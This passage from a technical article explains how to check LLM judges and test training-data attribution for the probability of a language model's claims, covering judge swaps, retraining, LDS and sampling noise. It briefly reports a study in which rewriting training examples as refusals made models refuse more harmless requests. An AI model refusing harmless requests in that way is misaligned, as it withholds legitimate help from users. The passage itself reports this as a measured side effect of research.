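Suppose the judge gives "Paris" 0.95, "The capital is Paris" 0.80, "It's Paris" 0.60 and everything else 0. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all three and gives the correct influences, 0 for A and 0.10 for B. A threshold of 0.7 rejects "It's Paris" and wrongly ranks A above B. The soft scores give 0.07 for A and 0.10 for B, which keeps the correct order but overstates A's influence. Soft scores are therefore less biased than a badly placed threshold but more biased than a good one.

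Graded scores work badly if they aren't probabilities. If the similarities from Hoche and colleagues' encoder were used directly as J(s), the average gap between a matching bare name and an answer whose key fact had been changed would be only 0.12. In their experiments with the entailment judge, uncertainty measures that kept its graded probabilities predicted mistakes better than measures that converted them to yes or no (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.61), but the two kinds of measure also combine the scores differently.

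Paulo and colleagues used soft scores throughout their study of bad advice. They found that changing the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned made no qualitative difference. That threshold affects only their outcome measure. Removing a sentence of concern about harm from the judge's prompt also barely changed the scores.

### Checking the judge

The most direct check is to change the judge and see whether the documents keep their order. The samples stay the same, so the second judge only supplies new weights, and both query gradients can go into one pass over the training data. The difference between them is

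∇P_J₁ − ∇P_J₂ = E[(J₁(s) − J₂(s)) g(s)],

so only the answers on which the judges disagree contribute. If the ranking moves, a researcher can read those answers and decide which judge applied the definition correctly. With two judges that differ only on "It's Paris", the cause would be obvious at once.

No published attribution study appears to have compared document rankings in this way. Hoche and colleagues swapped judges only to see the effect on predicting mistakes. Paulo and colleagues found a high correlation between two judges' scores, which is encouraging but not enough, since the remaining disagreement may be concentrated in one wording.

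A swap also can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine leading language models used as judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when several judges scored a set of student essays, nearly all their mistakes were scores below the human label, so the judges would have seemed to confirm one another. A swap is more informative if the second judge is of a different type, such as a list of accepted names for the capital in place of a language model.

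Hand labels can catch shared mistakes. Someone labels a sample of answers by the written definition, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and computes the false-accept and false-reject rates separately for each kind of wording. With 50 short and 50 long correct answers, false-reject rates of 10 and 25 per cent would be about two standard errors apart, so detecting smaller differences takes larger samples. Studies that label by hand usually report overall agreement instead. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two authors labelled 235 responses and agreed with the judge on 90.2 and 86.0 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.814 and 0.733. These are good figures, but a judge could reach them and still reject one common phrasing. *The Curious Case* comes closer to the check that attribution needs. It reports accuracies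 of about 92 per cent for short answers and 94 per cent for long ones, though it doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects.

A researcher can look for many patterns in the judge's mistakes at once with a regression that predicts its verdict from an answer's length, its format, whether it hedges, and the human label. The label is essential because long answers may be wrong more often, and rejecting them for being wrong is not a length bias. The closest precedent is a 2024 method by Dubois and colleagues that uses regression to remove the effect of length from judges' preferences, as described in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). That paper also found that judges give inconsistent verdicts on the same content in different languages, so language should also be a predictor if the model sometimes answers in French. Padding an answer without adding facts, as in *Judging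 the Judges*, tests for length bias without any labels.

These checks mean little unless the class definition accompanies the ranking. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for checkers in reinforcement learning, but attribution has no equivalent yet. A useful report would include the questions, the definition, the judge and its exact prompt, the threshold and the hand-measured error rates. The prompt matters because it can change which mistakes a judge makes without changing its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, adding long examples to a bare prompt left accuracy at about 96 per cent but raised the number of answers that the judges marked too strictly from 76 to 226. For the cheese, the definition would also have to specify whether "It's made in Italy and Canada" makes the claim.

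## Testing the attribution by retraining

Even with an accurate judge, a ranking of training documents is only a prediction of what the model would do without them. The direct way to test it is to remove the documents:

1. Delete the top-ranked documents, for example the highest 1 per cent.
2. Retrain the model on the rest with the same settings.
3. Sample new answers to the same questions.
4. Label the answers with the same judge and the same class definition, and compute the share in C.
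5. Repeat the procedure with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed, and compare the two shares.

The random removal is necessary because losing any data can change a model. Quirke and colleagues ran this kind of test with a fixed measurement. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text about biosecurity and used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to the model's score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top tenth of the tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while retraining without a random tenth raised it by 0.003.

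This test examines only the top of the ranking. A method could pass it and still order the remaining documents badly.

### The linear datamodeling score

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests predictions for many random removals instead of one chosen removal. Ilyas and Engstrom compute it in three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each of which leaves out the same fraction, such as 1 per cent.
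2. For each subset, retrain the model and measure f. Also predict f without retraining, by taking the original model's value and subtracting the influence of every example left out.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured values over all the subsets.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means it did no better than chance.

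To use P_C as the target, a researcher samples and judges answers from every retrained model. Suppose the original model has P_C = 0.55 and four retrained models give these results (invented figures):

| Retrained model | Predicted P_C | Measured P_C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.56 |

The predictions rank models 2 and 3 in the wrong order and the others correctly, so the LDS is 0.8. On a single prompt, the LDS is the same whether the target is P_C, its logarithm or its log-odds.

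The LDS uses only ranks, so it does not test the size of the predicted effects. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK before plotting them because they were off by orders of magnitude. The LDS also gives little information about the effect of removing all the top documents at once, since a random 1 per cent of the data contains only about 1 per cent of them. A complete test therefore needs both the LDS and direct removal of the top documents.

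### Accuracy on fixed strings

Quirke and colleagues measured the LDS of four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. The table gives each method's average LDS over 50 test items, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
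| SOURCE | a few segments of the run, with gradients and curvature held constant in each | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

The methods that use more of the training run score higher. MAGIC also benefits because the test concerns the single run that it differentiates through. Ilyas and Engstrom report a similar gap when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a larger model, on instructions. MAGIC scored 0.97 when they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, while the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, because its linear prediction gets worse further from the original training set.

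No comparable table for class probabilities seems to exist. The figures above may not carry over, because estimating a class probability by sampling adds noise to both the query gradient and the P_C measured for every retrained model.

### Sampling noise

The loss on a fixed text needs no sampling, so a researcher can compute it exactly for each retrained model. P_C usually has to be estimated. If removing some documents lowers it from 45 to 40 per cent, the difference equals two standard errors when each model supplies

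n = 4 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.05² = 780

independent completions. This is a modest standard. If the true drop is five points, half of all such experiments will measure a smaller one and miss the threshold. Having an 80 per cent chance of reaching it takes about 1,530 completions per model.

The LDS is harder to measure than a single difference, because most random removals barely change the model. If P_C has a standard deviation of one percentage point across the retrained models, 780 completions from each model would add sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Even a perfect attribution method would then score only about 0.5. Raising that score to 0.95 would take about 23,000 completions from each model.

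Real effects can be much smaller. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, retrained a 152-million-parameter model many times, each time leaving out a random 1 per cent of the data from a short stretch of training. In the earliest stretch they studied, the loss on test problems varied by only 0.00027 between removals, on a baseline of 0.342. If the logarithm of a class probability of 0.45 changed by the same amount, detecting the change from fresh samples would take over 100 million completions per model.

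Reusing one set of judged samples avoids most of this work. The researcher judges completions from the original model once, then estimates P_C for each retrained model by importance sampling, weighting each completion by its probability under the retrained model divided by its probability under the original. If the two models are nearly identical, the ratios are close to 1 and the noise in the estimated change shrinks with the change. For example, if the ratios vary by about 10 per cent, 780 completions estimate the change in P_C to within about 0.24 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for fresh samples. Reusing samples therefore suits the small random removals of the LDS. A large removal can make the retrained model often give answers that the original almost never gave, so the direct test needs fresh samples.

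### Differences between training runs

These calculations assume that the two models differ only because of the removed documents, but changing only the random seed can also change a model's behavior, as it did in Nautiyal's three runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. The training data determine this distribution, and attribution should predict how it would change if some of the data were removed. Both the average and the spread of a measurement may change. The paper also considers the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It interprets the usual LDS as a test of predicted changes in the average.

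In one example, a curve was fitted many times to a small set of points. Removing one point changed the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

They then compared rankings of random subsets of training data by their effect on the mean and on the variance. The two rankings shared 8 per cent of their top tenth for a network that predicts the strength of concrete, and 11 per cent for a network that reads handwritten digits. Two unrelated rankings would share 10 per cent. Rankings by the mean and by the Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47 and 54 per cent, respectively. These were small networks, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for a language model's claims. If the same holds for language models, averaging over seeds may miss documents that have little effect on the average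 P_C but strongly affect whether a given run ends near 0.1 or near 0.9.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also revisited earlier reports that influence functions fail to predict the effect of removing a single example. They too found a correlation near zero when they compared individual runs, but when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 0.9. Removing one example has a real effect, but it is much smaller than the variation between runs, so a practical test has to remove documents in groups.

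Variation between runs also limits how much extra completions help. Suppose that P_C has a standard deviation of five points across seeds (an invented figure). To detect a five-point drop at two standard errors, we would need eight runs with the documents and eight without, even with unlimited completions. With 780 completions per model we would need nine of each, and with 100 we would need sixteen. Using the same initialisation and data order for both versions can reduce the number of runs, but only if the two runs stay similar after the removal.

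### Scores that hold for one run

MAGIC's near-perfect LDS comes from fine-tuning experiments. Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on models they trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", verbal descriptions and code. They tested the models on 200 problems that combined addition and multiplication in an order absent from training.

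MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, failed on an 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps. The vector it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, a rate that would compound to more than fifty orders of magnitude over the run, and 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Capping the vector's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

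Attributing short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger, 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from four saved checkpoints and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was about 0.99 for three stretches and 0.86 for the one that began as the skill first appeared. Accuracy depended on the training settings. In the smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps had an LDS of −0.08. MAGIC's simplest competitor, a dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, also had an LDS of −0.08 in one test.

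The accurate scores didn't carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks of text but changed the batch size, optimiser or numerical setting, the rankings of the blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. But Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds when they compared gradients at the end of fine-tuning. The difference in methods may explain part of the gap, since MAGIC's scores depend on when the model saw each example and how training continued, which a comparison at the final checkpoint leaves out. The tasks and data also differ, so comparing the two studies can't show what caused the gap.

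Results were more stable for groups of documents. Across runs, worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented among the highest-scoring blocks and almost as overrepresented among the lowest-scoring ones, so the model was sensitive to these formats in both directions. Lee and colleagues therefore also deleted each format and retrained with three seeds, removing 3,200 of 25,600 blocks each time and comparing the result with a random deletion of the same size.

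| Deleted | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Verbal descriptions | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

The worked examples shared the format of the test, which may account for much of their effect. Deleting web text raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 57 per cent, which is another explanation for the gain. Similar shifts could affect the test of a claim, because deleting many documents about Italian cheese also raises the share of every other subject. A control should therefore remove documents on a related subject as well as random ones.

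This work suggests two ways to attribute a claim, depending on the purpose. To explain why one particular model calls caciocavallo Canadian, we can use scores that hold only for that training run and test them by retraining with the same seed. Deciding which kinds of data to leave out of the next model requires patterns that recur across seeds, and these may exist only for kinds of document, such as recipe pages or travel guides.

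### Finding relevant documents

Another test checks whether high-scoring documents contain the evidence the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw the full corpus, and the other saw it without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were a known cause of the first model's correct answers. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

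For grammar, the best results ranged from 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself" to 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, they were at most 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on another. On the second corpus, about two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France. Such sentences are far more common than those that mention both, and they may teach the model which answers are likely in general, so ranking them highly isn't necessarily an error.

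Removing the evidence was also less effective for facts. Deleting all the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues had linked to the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, from 19 and 21 per cent on the two corpora. Some wrong answers became right. For example, removing the mentions of Warsaw could make the model choose Prague as the Czech capital because Warsaw had become a less likely answer. P_C can likewise rise when a researcher removes evidence for a rival meaning, so the test should record the probabilities of the main rivals too.

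Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed per corpus size and didn't retrain without the documents that the influence methods ranked highest. Their results show how often the scores find sentences of the expected kind, but not whether removing the top-ranked sentences would change the model more than removing others. Sentences of the expected kind may not be the ones whose removal changes the model most. Yu and colleagues found that deleting every example annotated as stating a fact did less damage than deleting the examples ranked highest.

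### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared three ways of using the same attribution scores to change the training data. They studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer, in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Using EK-FAC, they picked the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen abstention most, and the 2.5 per cent predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and rewriting the answers. They also made each change to randomly chosen examples.

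Deletion and doubling gave weak, inconsistent results that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made them abstain less. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, one of ten benchmarks in the experiment. Higher scores are better, and training on the unmodified data gave 0.841.

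| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to strengthen refusal slightly lowered the score, while doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken it slightly raised it. Both results contradict the influence scores, though the differences are small. Rewriting examples as refusals also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

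Deletion and doubling change an example's weight, so they test the influence formula directly. Rewriting changes the example's gradient, and Luo and colleagues warn against treating the result as a test of the formula. Rewriting does show that the scores locate examples where a change of content has a large effect, and Epifano's experiment with corrected medical advice also suggests this. A researcher testing which documents taught a model a claim should delete them rather than rewrite them, because changing "Canada" to "Italy" in the top documents both removes the old evidence for the claim and adds new evidence against it.

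The weak results may partly reflect the choice of measurement. Luo and colleagues computed influence on the likelihood of specific written abstentions, but counted an abstention in any wording as a success. P_C avoids this mismatch by measuring the probability of a meaning instead of a particular string. Paulo and colleagues built their query from judged samples and found that deletion had a small effect in the predicted direction. No study has compared the two kinds of query on the same model and data.

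### A protocol for class probabilities

A convincing test of a class attribution would combine these precautions:

1. **Fix the measurement first.** Settle the class definition and the judge before ranking any documents.
2. **Use separate samples for scoring and testing.** Build the query gradient from one batch of completions and estimate the original model's P_C from another. A claim often attracts attention because it came up unusually often in one batch. If that batch also supplies the baseline, P_C will seem to fall after any removal. Reusing the batch in a reweighted LDS is worse still, because the same sampling errors then enter both the predictions and the measurements.
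3. **Remove several sets of documents of equal size.** Besides the documents that rank highest for the class, remove a random set with similar lengths and subjects, and the set with the largest loss gradients regardless of direction. The gradient-size control matters because size alone often did better than targeted methods in Nautiyal's tests. Adding the documents that rank highest for a single string would show whether the class gradient improves on the usual method.
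4. **Keep the training schedule the same.** Give every version the same number of steps, and use the same set of seeds for each. Nine seeds for each of these four sets and for the full data make 45 training runs, which is realistic for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one. For pretraining, a researcher can continue from a saved checkpoint for a short stretch, as Lee and colleagues did, and limit the conclusion to that stretch.
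5. **Judge all the new answers twice.** Mix the answers from all the models together so that nobody can tell which model produced them, and have a second judge of a different kind label them too.
6. **Compute the uncertainty across training runs.** Ten thousand completions from one retrained model are still a single run. Report P_C for every seed, with its mean and its spread, along with the probabilities of the main rival answers and of a few unrelated claims.
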